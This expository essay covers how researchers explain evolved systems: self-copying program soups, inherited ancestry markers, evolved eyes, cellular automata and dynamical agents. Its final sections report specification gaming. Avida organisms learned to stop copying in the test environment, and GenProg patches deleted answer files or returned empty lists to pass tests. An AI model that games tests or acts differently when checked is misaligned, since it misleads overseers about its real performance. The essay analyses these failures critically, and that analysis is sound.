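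If no self-copying program took over, the number of different tags fell slowly to about 3 million and stayed there. During a takeover, the number collapsed and a few tags dominated the soup. In one run, the researchers traced these tags back to the string where the first self-copying program appeared, at about epoch 2,355, and to the copying events that assembled it. That program couldn't tolerate zeros, and after a period of what the researchers call "zero-poisoning", a new family of self-copying programs took over.

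Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, rather than from lucky starting strings or random mutations. They ran 1,000 soups for 128 epochs, long enough for a self-copying program present at the start to take over, and saw only three takeovers. Switching off random mutation in the longer runs didn't make takeovers rarer.

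Some of the same researchers have since challenged this conclusion. The 2024 study detected self-copying programs by how much a compressor could shrink the soup, which works only after those programs have taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests one program at a time. It runs the program next to random noise, runs the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and continues for five rounds. After repeating this several times with different noise, it checks how many of the 64 bytes consistently survived. The researchers could then count how many programs each method tested before finding the first that copied itself.

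| Method | Programs tested, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Running the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, with every byte equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with the mix of bytes that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, half of whose bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but treating the value 64 as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one string apart, so a program copies itself to the right place. By these counts, the last method is about 53 times as fast as the soup, although the paper reports roughly 25.

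The table is good evidence that interaction between programs isn't an especially powerful way to find self-copying ones. But the last two methods rely on people who know what a self-copying program needs. Without such help, the soup was about six times as fast as random strings and arrived at a better mix of bytes. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, had already noticed that random search could find self-copying programs in the language Lisp.

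A program still needs interaction to spread, because it has to write to other strings. When Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that would have combined too many previously copied pieces, self-copying programs still appeared but didn't take over the soup.

The tags still showed how one self-copying program came together, but not whether copying had made such an event more likely. Answering that required a comparison with soups without copying.

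### When the record is too big

As *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) explains, a complete record of ancestry grows with the number of generations times the population size. In Lenski's experiment, that comes to about 57 million entries per population, which is easy to store. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger simulation, which ran 191 million very simple organisms for 5 million generations on a chip with 850,000 processors. It took 24 minutes and involved 954 trillion births. At eight bytes per birth, a complete record would take up about 7,600 terabytes.

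The usual solution is to prune extinct branches. When an organism dies without living descendants, the software deletes its entry, then checks whether it can delete the parent's entry too. This keeps the complete line of descent of every living organism. But it removes the extinct lineages, so nobody can tell from the record how many times a mutation arose and died out before it succeeded.

Pruning is also awkward when relatives are on different processors, because each processor has to get information from the others about which branches have died out. A crash or a lost message can damage the record. *Trust, but Verify* (2026) notes that on a chip like Singhvi's, any memory used for records leaves less for the simulation.

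Matthew Moreno, Emily Dolson and Charles Ofria developed an alternative, hereditary stratigraphy, that stores the history in the organisms themselves. Each newborn inherits its parent's list of random markers and adds one of its own. The markers have no effect on how the organism behaves. Here are three organisms after six generations, with markers of one bit each:

| Organism | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
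| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A and B first differ at the fifth marker, so their last common ancestor lived no later than generation 4. C differs from both at the third marker, so its lineage had split off from theirs by generation 2. Either split could have happened earlier, because two unrelated one-bit markers match half the time. On average, these chance matches make the estimate one generation too late. Larger markers would rarely match by chance, but they take more memory.

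The list of markers can't keep growing, so organisms discard old ones according to a shared rule. One rule keeps markers spread evenly over the whole history, and another keeps more of the recent ones. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (2024) tests both rules in various evolutionary scenarios.

Singhvi and colleagues measured the accuracy of the reconstructed trees in simulations of 100 organisms over 500 generations, in which they also recorded the true ancestry. For groups of three organisms, they checked whether the reconstructed and true trees had the same two as the closest relatives. The trees disagreed about 2 per cent of the time with 64 one-bit markers and 37 per cent of the time with eight. Random guessing would give about 67 per cent.

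Their faster method also reconstructed the ancestry of a billion organisms sampled from the big simulation in under three hours. The largest earlier reconstruction covered 10,000 organisms. There was no true record to compare the billion-organism tree with, and the 2 per cent figure may not apply to it. The small tests used 64 markers to cover 500 generations, while the big simulation used the same number to cover up to 5 million. Most of those markers were kept for recent generations, so the older branches are probably much less certain.

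*Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) concludes that exact tracking and inherited markers are each better in some circumstances. Markers are enough for many questions about whole populations. For example, *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) uses the shape of a population's family tree to infer the conditions under which it evolved. But the markers don't contain the ancestors' code, so finding a step like the loss of NAND would require saving that code as well.

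### Rerunning the evolution of eyes

Even a complete record covers only what happened. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) ran simulated evolution repeatedly under different conditions to learn why different kinds of eyes evolve. Their agents start with a single eye containing one light receptor, and an evolutionary algorithm alters the eyes. Each new agent learns from scratch to use its own eyes, by trial and error, and its fitness is its average reward after training.

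The agents' eyes evolved differently depending on the task. When the task was to get through a maze quickly, the agents evolved seven small eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. When the task was to tell food from similar-looking poison, they evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. The researchers repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds.

They then kept the second design fixed and let only pupil size evolve. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which made the image sharper but darker, and performance levelled off. After 30 generations, the researchers also let the eyes evolve a transparent element that could bend light. Performance dipped at first, but the elements gradually developed into lenses. The pupils could then be larger without blurring the image, and the agents got much better at finding food.

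This is a good explanation of why a lens is useful, because it includes what happens without one. But it depends on what the researchers allowed to vary. The agents in the maze didn't evolve compound eyes like those of most insects, which Tiwary and colleagues attribute to biological details missing from their model. The experiments also don't explain how any particular agent's neural network tells food from poison.

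### Does a history explain how something works?

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers need to know a neural network's history to understand it. The title is Saphra's term for methods that look at a network only after training. Training usually adjusts the weights of a single network and doesn't select among many, so it isn't evolution in the sense used here. But as with evolution, people don't design the internal organisation of the result.

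Saphra thinks such methods can mistake leftovers for working parts. Like the human tailbone, a feature may have had a use early on and lost it later. Her example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) is neurons that respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as pictures of cats. A network performs better if researchers prevent it from developing these neurons during training, even though they look essential to recognising cats.

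Researchers can also use history to rule out mistaken explanations. Saphra's coauthors found that when they trained a text classifier repeatedly, the resulting networks fell into distinct clusters that handled new inputs differently. But one cluster might have consisted of networks that hadn't finished training. The researchers checked copies saved during training and found that some networks moved to the better cluster, while others became more firmly stuck where they were. Outsiders often can't make this check on commercial models, because companies rarely release the intermediate copies.

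Saphra also uses timing as evidence. In one kind of language model, an internal structure appeared just before the model rapidly improved at some difficult grammar. This suggests that the structure helps with the grammar, but another change at the same time could be responsible. Saphra acknowledges the general problem in her essay, where she writes that "Causal claims require interventions!"

The cat neuron example shows only that a network can do without these neurons if it never develops them. A network that did develop them may have come to rely on them, so removing them after training could still do harm. Similarly, EQU evolved in many ways, using different instructions each time, but in the organism that Lenski and colleagues examined, removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed the ability to perform EQU.

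Saphra distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way, and says her own research is about the second question. A system's history is clearly relevant to the second question, but it isn't always necessary or sufficient for answering the first. Wolfson and colleagues worked out how their evolved binary search works without examining its ancestors. Thompson and Layzell examined their circuit's first ancestor to respond to frequency, and still couldn't identify what stored the length of a pulse.

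Deleting every record of an evolved program's ancestors would not change how the program runs. So experiments on the program itself could, in principle, uncover anything that its history reveals about how it works now. In practice, the history may be the only reason anyone thinks of the right experiment. Lenski and colleagues had no reason to try restoring one particular instruction in an organism that could already perform EQU until they saw that its grandparent could perform NAND and its parent could not.

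## How is behaviour explained when no part has its own function?

Lenski and colleagues could list the 35 instructions that EQU depended on in one organism. Such a list explains much less in a cellular automaton, where every cell follows the same rule, or in a small neural network where each unit affects most of the others. These systems lack the separable parts that Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen think understanding requires. Researchers have still explained some of them, for example by describing patterns that move across many cells or the paths that a whole network's state can take.

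### Are most cells black or white?

In the 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield, Rajarshi Das and Peter Hraber evolved cellular automata at the Santa Fe Institute. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, describes a ring of 149 cells, each black or white. If most cells start black, the whole ring has to turn black within 298 steps, and otherwise white. An ordinary program would count the cells, but here each cell sees only itself and three neighbours on either side, so no cell can count the ring.

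Seven cells can be black or white in 2⁷ = 128 ways. The rule table has one output for each, so the genotype has 128 bits and there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. An obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority colour in its seven-cell neighbourhood, got none of the test rings right, because black and white regions form quickly and then neither can displace the other.

Crutchfield and colleagues ran their evolutionary algorithm 300 times, with 100 rules per generation for 100 generations. In 11 runs, the best rules turned nearly every ring the same colour. In 280 runs, they turned the ring one colour unless it contained a block of the other colour large enough to grow and take over, usually seven or eight cells. Only nine runs produced rules that compared larger regions.

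| Rule | Correct on 149 cells | On 599 cells | On 999 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A block-growing rule | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| One of the nine other rules | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-growing rules scored about 90 per cent during evolution. Many of the rings used during evolution were mostly one colour, while the rings in the final test had randomly coloured cells, so black and white were nearly equal. Block-growing also fails on long rings, because a long ring will probably contain a block of seven whichever colour is in the majority.

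People had already written a better rule by hand, the Gács-Kurdyumov-Levin (GKL) rule, which was designed for research on reliable computation. A white cell takes the majority colour among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to its left, and a black cell does the same on its right. This rule gets about 82 per cent of random 149-cell rings right, roughly the best result for a hand-written rule. *Gene Expression Programming* reports evolved rules with 82.51 and 82.55 per cent, slightly better than all the human-written rules of the time. Crutchfield and colleagues also tested a rule from Hugues Juillé and Jordan Pollack, who had evolved the test rings along with the rules. It got 86.3 per cent.

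### Boundaries that race each other

The 128 entries of the 77.5 per cent rule are easy to read, but they don't show how the rule compares regions. A plot of the ring at successive steps is more helpful. The ring soon fills with white, black and checkerboard regions. Crutchfield and colleagues call such a pattern a regular domain if it can occur anywhere on the ring and the rule always turns it into the same kind of pattern.

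The researchers then filter out the domains. A small program reads each row and identifies which domain each cell belongs to. It prints cells white where they fit a domain's pattern and black where the pattern breaks. This leaves a few thin black lines, which are the boundaries between domains. The researchers call these boundaries particles because they move at constant speeds and change when they collide.

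| Left of the boundary | Right of the boundary | Movement per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | White | None |
| White | Checkerboard | 1 cell left |
| Checkerboard | Black | 1 cell right |
| Black | Checkerboard | 3 cells right |
| Checkerboard | White | 3 cells left |

The sixth possible boundary, with white on the left and black on the right, immediately splits in two, and a checkerboard grows from that point.

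Suppose the ring has settled into 60 white cells and 89 black ones. The checkerboard grows into both regions at one cell per step. After 60 steps it has filled the white region, and its left edge hits the stationary boundary between black and white. This collision produces a boundary with black behind it, which moves right at three cells per step. The checkerboard's other edge is 120 cells ahead and moving at one cell per step, so the new boundary catches it after another 60 steps. The two boundaries cancel out, leaving the whole ring black. If the white region had been the larger one, the same process would have turned the whole ring white.

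A contest in the middle of a crowded ring can end without a winner. Suppose 10 white cells followed by 16 black ones lie between two stationary boundaries. Each side of the checkerboard hits a boundary and produces a fast particle, and the two particles collide. The collision leaves a new stationary boundary 12 cells to the right of where white originally met black, and black has gained six cells in total. In general, the shift is twice the difference between the regions' lengths. The position of the new boundary therefore preserves the result of this contest for the next one.

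### How well does the particle account predict?

The account explains why another of the nine rules does worse, scoring 76.6 per cent on 149 cells and 64.1 per cent on 999. This rule uses stripes in place of the checkerboard, and its particles close in on a black region twice as fast as on a white one. One test ring had a black region of 85 cells and a white region of 64. The black region disappeared first even though it was larger, as expected from those speeds.

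Crutchfield and colleagues also built models that contain only particles. Each model starts with a random mix of particles, in the proportions found in real runs once the domains have formed. It then calculates where they move and what their collisions produce, without using the rule table. The researchers compared models with real automata for the 77.5 per cent rule and five of its ancestors.

| Generation in which the rule appeared | Measured score | Model's prediction |
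| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The largest error, at generation 18, occurs because that rule produces another temporary domain, which the model leaves out. *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata* (Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1998) also reports close agreement between particle models and the automata.

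These predictions are good, though they rely partly on data from the real runs. The model doesn't explain how the first few steps turn a random ring into domains, and some errors happen during those steps. Matching an average score is also easier than predicting the result for each ring.

Interventions provide separate evidence. The checkerboard appeared in the generation-8 rule, but changing either or both of the table entries that maintain it did not affect that rule's score. In the generation-17 rule, removing the checkerboard lowered the score from 59.5 to 54 per cent. The checkerboard therefore became useful only after it had evolved, as the account implies, since contests between regions had become much more common by generation 17. The next step in the lineage also fits the particle account. In the generation-17 rule, the boundary between black and white drifts right by a third of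 a cell per step, which favours black. In its offspring the boundary stands still, and the score rises by almost ten points.

The particle account scales well with ring size, because the same five boundaries are enough for 149 cells or 999. However, each new rule needs a new catalogue, which is longer when the domains are more complicated. In *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata*, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove a limit on how many different results a collision can have. The limit depends on how much information the particles store. *Particle-Based Computation*, a reading list last updated in April 2025, notes that particles seem to appear often when people evolve local rules for global tasks. But with only nine successes in 300 runs, an analyst can't count on finding particles.

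### Why no rule is perfect

In 1995, Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no two-state cellular automaton can do this task perfectly on rings of every size. One reason is that a perfect rule can never let the majority change colour along the way. The automaton keeps no record of earlier steps, so it would then classify the new majority instead of the original one.

If the rule deletes any lone black cell surrounded by white, it fails on a ring with one long black block and many lone black cells, in which black is ahead by a single cell. All the lone cells vanish at the next step, and the ends of the block can gain only a few cells, so white takes the lead. If the rule instead turns a lone black cell into two or more, a similar ring with white just ahead will switch to a black majority. So a lone black cell must leave exactly one black cell at every step. But then a ring with a single black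 cell never turns all white, so the rule fails.

The proof depends on how the task is defined. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fukś, 1997) shows that two very simple rules solve the task perfectly if one runs first and the other then takes over. This requires something outside the automaton to count the steps and switch the rules.

### The edge of chaos

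Norman Packard had evolved rules for the same task earlier and concluded, much more broadly, that evolution favours rules at the edge of chaos when a task requires complex computation. He measured λ, the fraction of the rule table's outputs that are black. Chris Langton had proposed that as λ rises from 0, typical automata go from orderly to chaotic behaviour, and that the ones best able to compute lie near the transition. For rules of this size, Packard put the transitions at about 0.25 and 0.80, and his evolved populations clustered around 0.24 and 0.83.

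In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) ran a similar experiment and got quite different results. After 30 runs, their rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, with none in the regions where Packard's had clustered.

They also had a theoretical reason to expect values near 0.5, because the task treats black and white alike. A rule with mostly white outputs will remove black cells from some rings that have a black majority, and may leave them with a white majority. Capcarrère and Sipper (2001) later proved in *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* that a rule must have λ = 0.5 to classify every ring correctly, even if a different pattern represents the answer.

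But λ can approach 0.5 even without selection for performance on the task. When Mitchell and colleagues chose parents at random, most of the population was near 0.5 within ten generations. Mutation and recombination move λ towards 0.5 because most rules have values near it. There are about 16 million times as many rule tables with 64 black outputs as with 32.

Selection then pulled the population slightly away from the centre. A rule that grows black blocks should avoid creating them by accident, which is easier if most of its outputs are white. Rules that grow white blocks have the opposite bias. Each run settled on one side, so the combined results had two peaks. These peaks don't mark the best rules either. The GKL rule lies between them, at λ = 0.5, and scored about 98 per cent on the researchers' easier test, compared with 95 per cent for the best evolved rules.

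Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's results differed from theirs. Packard had penalised rules that were too similar to others, but when they added a similar penalty, they still didn't get his clusters. He also hadn't reported how well the rules at each λ performed, so his clusters may not have contained good rules. Anyone who finds that evolved solutions share a feature should at least check whether solutions that have it score better, and whether it also appears without selection.

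### An agent that catches circles

The second approach describes how a system's whole state changes over time. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, applies it to a simulated agent that moves left and right while an object falls towards it. An evolutionary algorithm selected agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds. The agent has seven distance sensors, each connected to its own unit in a neural network. These seven units send signals to five more, which are all connected to one another and drive two motor units.

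Each unit has an activity y that changes continuously:

τᵢ × dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

The activity of unit i decays at a rate set by τᵢ, while the other units and the outside input Iᵢ raise or lower it. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps each unit's output between 0 and 1, and θⱼ shifts the activity at which unit j switches on.

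In these networks, even a single unit connected to itself can remember whether an input lasted longer than a certain time, although it contains neither a clock nor a separate memory. Suppose τ = 1, w = 8 and θ = −4. Without input, the unit's activity settles at 0.17 if it starts below 4 and at 7.83 if it starts above 4. Suppose it starts at 0.17 and receives an input of 3. After one time unit, its activity has reached about 2.5, so it falls back to 0.17 if the input stops then. After two time units, its activity has passed 4, so it continues to 7.83 even if the input stops. The input has to last about 1.7 time units for the activity to reach 4.

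The agent is harder to analyse because its own movement changes what it senses. Beer deals with this by describing the agent and its environment as two systems, each of which affects the other:

da/dt = A(a, S(e))

de/dt = E(e, M(a))

Here a is the state of the network's 14 units and e is the object's position relative to the agent, which takes two numbers, so there are 16 numbers to follow. A and E are the laws by which a and e change. S and M represent the body. S turns the object's position into sensor signals, and M turns motor activity into movement. Beer first studies the combined system, then how the agent and the environment together produce its behaviour, and finally which properties of the units are responsible for the agent's contribution.

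With this split, we can freeze a circle or diamond at each position, let the network settle and see which way the agent would move. A map of these movements shows where each object attracts or repels the agent. In a real trial the object keeps falling, and the network's response always lags somewhat. By the time the network responds to an object on the left, the agent may already have moved past it. The agent therefore scans back and forth under the object before either staying there or moving away.

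If this account is right, we shouldn't expect one unit to detect circles, or the agent to choose at one moment. Beer tested the timing by swapping a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, partway through the fall. The agent responded to the new object if the swap came early, and continued as if nothing had changed if it came late. For swaps in between, the result depended on the details of the trial, so the agent seems to commit gradually.

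The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling", but questioned how far the approach could be extended. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, think Beer's models are useful partly because they correct expectations about what a behaviour requires, such as the expectation that catching one shape and avoiding another takes a recognition module followed by a decision module. A model can correct these expectations even if no animal works the same way.

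The method scales poorly, because networks can have a huge number of stable states. Five unconnected copies of the example unit have 2⁵ = 32 stable states, and fifty copies have more than 10¹⁵. Connecting the copies can remove many of these states or create other behaviour, such as oscillation. Nobody can draw a map of 50 dimensions, so anyone analysing a larger network has to hope that its activity stays close to a few dimensions.

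### Information beyond the sensors

Beer's account leaves open whether such an agent has anything like an internal picture of the world. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose a way to measure this. Their quantity R, for representation, is the information that the state of the brain and the state of the world share beyond what the sensors carry at that moment:

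R = I(W; B | S) = H(W | S) − H(W | S, B)

W is the state of the world, B the state of the brain and S the sensor readings. H(W | S) is how uncertain we are about the world, in bits, if we know only the sensor readings. H(W | S, B) is how uncertain we still are if we also know the brain state.

Suppose a block drifts left or right with equal probability and is now directly above the agent, where the sensors give the same reading in both cases. The sensors leave one bit of uncertainty about the block's direction. If a memory cell recorded the side the block came from, reading that cell removes all the uncertainty, and R is 1. If the cell is right only 90 per cent of the time, R is about 0.53. If it copies the current sensor reading, R is 0. The measure subtracts the information the sensors carry because otherwise a camera would count as having a rich representation of whatever is in front of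 it.

The measure also works when no single part contains the information. Here two memory cells record the direction together:

| Block's direction | States of the two cells, equally likely |
| --- | --- |
| Left | 00 or 11 |
| Right | 01 or 10 |

Each cell is 0 half the time whichever way the block is going, so R is 0 for either cell alone. R is 1 for the pair, because the cells match only if the block is going left. Disabling either cell destroys the memory, but this knockout does not show that the information was in that cell. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) builds on this idea with a method for finding which groups of nodes hold given information, and treats such cases as a form of encryption.

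Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, a task much like Beer's. The agents' sensors have a gap in the middle, so a single reading may not reveal a block's size. The agents used either ordinary artificial neural networks or Markov brains, in which evolved logic gates update nodes that are either on or off (*Markov Brains*, 2017). In both kinds of network, R rose over the generations as the agents improved at the task. It also rose within an agent's lifetime as the agent gathered information about a block.

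We would expect this rise if agents need memory to do well, but a high R doesn't show that an agent uses what it represents. A cell could record a block's direction perfectly without affecting either motor. R also depends on which features of the world the researchers include in W. An agent that remembered only the block's speed would score 0 if W included only size and direction.

R is therefore of little use for predicting what an agent will do next. At most, we can infer from it that two agents with the same sensor readings but different memories may act differently. We can test that by changing the memory while keeping the sensor readings the same. In the two-cell example, flipping one cell should make the agent act as if the block were going the other way, and flipping both should make no difference.

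The measure can be applied to any network whose states researchers can record, but the amount of data needed grows quickly with the network's size. A brain with 16 on-off nodes has 65,536 possible states, and if researchers see each one only once or twice, chance matches between states and the world will look like information. Searching every group of nodes is also impractical in large networks, since 100 nodes form more than 10³⁰ groups. According to *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018), Markov brains keep information in a few nodes, while the other evolved networks spread it across all their nodes, which makes these networks more vulnerable to noise.

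### Do the two accounts compete?

In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams gave both an informational and a dynamical account of a single evolved agent. The agent sees two objects fall, one after the other, and has to catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. In the informational account, the network stores the first object's size and then combines it with the second's, producing information about which is larger. In the dynamical account, the first object leaves the network in a state that depends on its size. The second object then pushes that state to one side of a boundary, where the agent catches the object, or to the other, where it avoids it.

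These descriptions don't contradict each other. In *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer compares information theory and dynamical systems theory to two lenses, and thinks the interesting question is what each reveals, not which is right.

The single unit with two stable activities shows how the lenses differ. If its input lasts one or two units of time with equal probability, the unit ends up holding one bit of information about the duration. If the input lasts two or three, the activity settles at 7.83 either way and the unit holds none, although its equation is the same. Anyone who knows the equation and how often each input occurs can calculate the information, but the single bit in the first case isn't enough to work out that the duration separating the two final activities is near 1.7. We need the dynamics to predict what happens when an input lasts 1.5.

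The informational account is more useful for comparing different mechanisms. The self-connected unit and the two memory cells have nothing in common physically, but each can hold one bit about something the sensors no longer detect. The informational account may also be the only one of the two that anyone can produce for a large network, at least for small groups of its nodes.

Researchers could accept every measurement of Beer's circle-catching agent, and make the same predictions about what it will catch, yet still disagree about whether it has representations. If a representation is a symbol stored in a definite place, the agent has none. By Marstaller and colleagues' definition, it probably does have representations, because its network lags behind its sensors and so carries traces of where the object has been.

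## Why can a high score mislead?

Beer's agent scored well by doing what he wanted, but Layzell's radio circuits scored well as oscillators without oscillating stably. An evolutionary algorithm copies designs that score higher, whether they are actually better or the measurement is faulty.

A large search easily finds faults that a person would rarely run into. Suppose one candidate in a million triggers a fault that scores higher than any design that works as intended. Someone who tries ten designs by hand will almost certainly miss it, but a search that tests ten million will find it about ten times. One hit may be enough, because that candidate's offspring soon fill the population. The fault may also be much easier to reach than the goal, as when a body only has to be tall to fall over but needs coordinated legs to walk.

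### Creatures that fell over

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, found that a high score can mislead when he evolved virtual creatures in 1994. The creatures were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that he wanted them to walk, so he scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned a somersault to get further.

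A rough calculation shows why toppling scored well. A pole that topples without its foot sliding moves its centre sideways by half its height. A 30-metre pole therefore moves its centre 15 metres, which over ten seconds averages 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. Doubling the height doubles the score. Sims's fitness function did not require the creature to keep moving under its own power. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before he scored its movement.

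Fixing one flaw in a fitness function can introduce another. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored the creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some scores improved almost tenfold. When he watched these creatures, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot, the block being scored, off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

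### Free energy from the simulator

In other cases the fitness function was reasonable but the simulated physics was wrong. When Sims evolved swimmers, some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step.

The error is easiest to calculate for a weight bouncing on a spring. A real spring without friction keeps the same energy for ever. With Euler's method,

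energy after a step = energy before × (1 + (ωh)²)

where h is the length of the step and ω is the rate of oscillation. If ωh is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1 per cent. If the weight bounces 30 times as fast, ωh is 0.3, and a hundred steps multiply the energy by more than 5,000. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they profited from the same kind of error, which is tiny for ordinary movements and large for fast ones. After he patched this and a fault in the collision code, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

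Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. Some bodies evolved to have just a few cells, and the time step became so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with a strong upward force, and the creatures vibrated across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the simulator set its time step.

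### Organisms that stopped copying during the test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how digital organisms become robust to mutation. Organisms in Avida can also evolve to copy themselves faster by performing rewarded tasks. To keep that from confusing the results, he had the system pause after every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

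Replication rates should never have risen, but after staying constant for a while, they started to climb. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied themselves faster everywhere else.

This could happen without the organisms having any concept of a test, because mutants that were fast on the test inputs died and those that were fast only on other inputs survived.

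Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. The system tested only new mutants, so it did not test exact copies of an organism that had passed. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

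### Results that look too good

Researchers often notice such problems because a result is suspiciously good. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he examined the simulator. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store. These numbers rolled over to zero, so the most violent braking counted as the gentlest.

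A solution's structure can also look wrong. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever it had just been rewarded for. Randomising the order solved the problem.

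But a strange-looking solution can be correct. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for a multiplexer, which forwards one selected input, and the set seemed too small to do the job. The researchers suspected a bug in the scoring, so they tested every possible case and found that the rules were right in all of them, though they couldn't yet explain why. They then read the code and found that the order in which the system evaluated the rules supplied part of the logic.

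### How much do the anecdotes show?

These stories come from researchers who were involved, and the collection's organisers call it a "greatest hits". They asked on mailing lists for submissions, received 90, and published 32. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. The organisers think that misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, but they suggest surveying practitioners in future work.

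The collection shows that exploits can happen in many kinds of system, but not how often they do. It includes only exploits that somebody noticed. If an error in a simulator made a robot only 5 per cent too fast, the researchers might have published the result without finding the error. We therefore can't tell whether the collection makes exploits seem more or less common than they are.

According to the collection, its stories have been fact-checked, but its details also need some care, since it exaggerates how sensitive Thompson's circuit was to temperature. For the repairs described here, the mechanisms at least make sense in themselves, and anyone could build a simulator with Euler's method and see the energy rise.

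### Patches that passed the tests

Automated program repair provides better measurements, because researchers can examine every patch a system produced. GenProg evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by how many tests it passes. The collection of anecdotes includes some of its failures. When MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a broken sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers. With the files gone, it and every other program in the population received perfect scores.

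GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined these patches, along with those from two related systems, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every test input, and correct if it removed the defect.

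| System | Defects reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported repairs failed the tests they were supposed to have passed. The scripts that ran the tests had wrongly accepted them. Some scripts checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, which normally means that it ended without an error, and did not check the output.

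Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, meaning those that passed every test, 104 were equivalent to removing a single piece of functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or returning early from a function. Such a patch can pass every test when the program crashes in a feature that few tests examine, because removing the feature also removes the crash. Some of the patches removed useful features or introduced security vulnerabilities.

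To see how much the search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, doing at least as well as the systems with more complicated searches.

They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, using corrected scripts and added tests that exposed those patches. It produced no patches, so the better tests blocked incorrect patches but didn't help the search find correct ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely express a correct patch. A later repair system could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only three of those patches.

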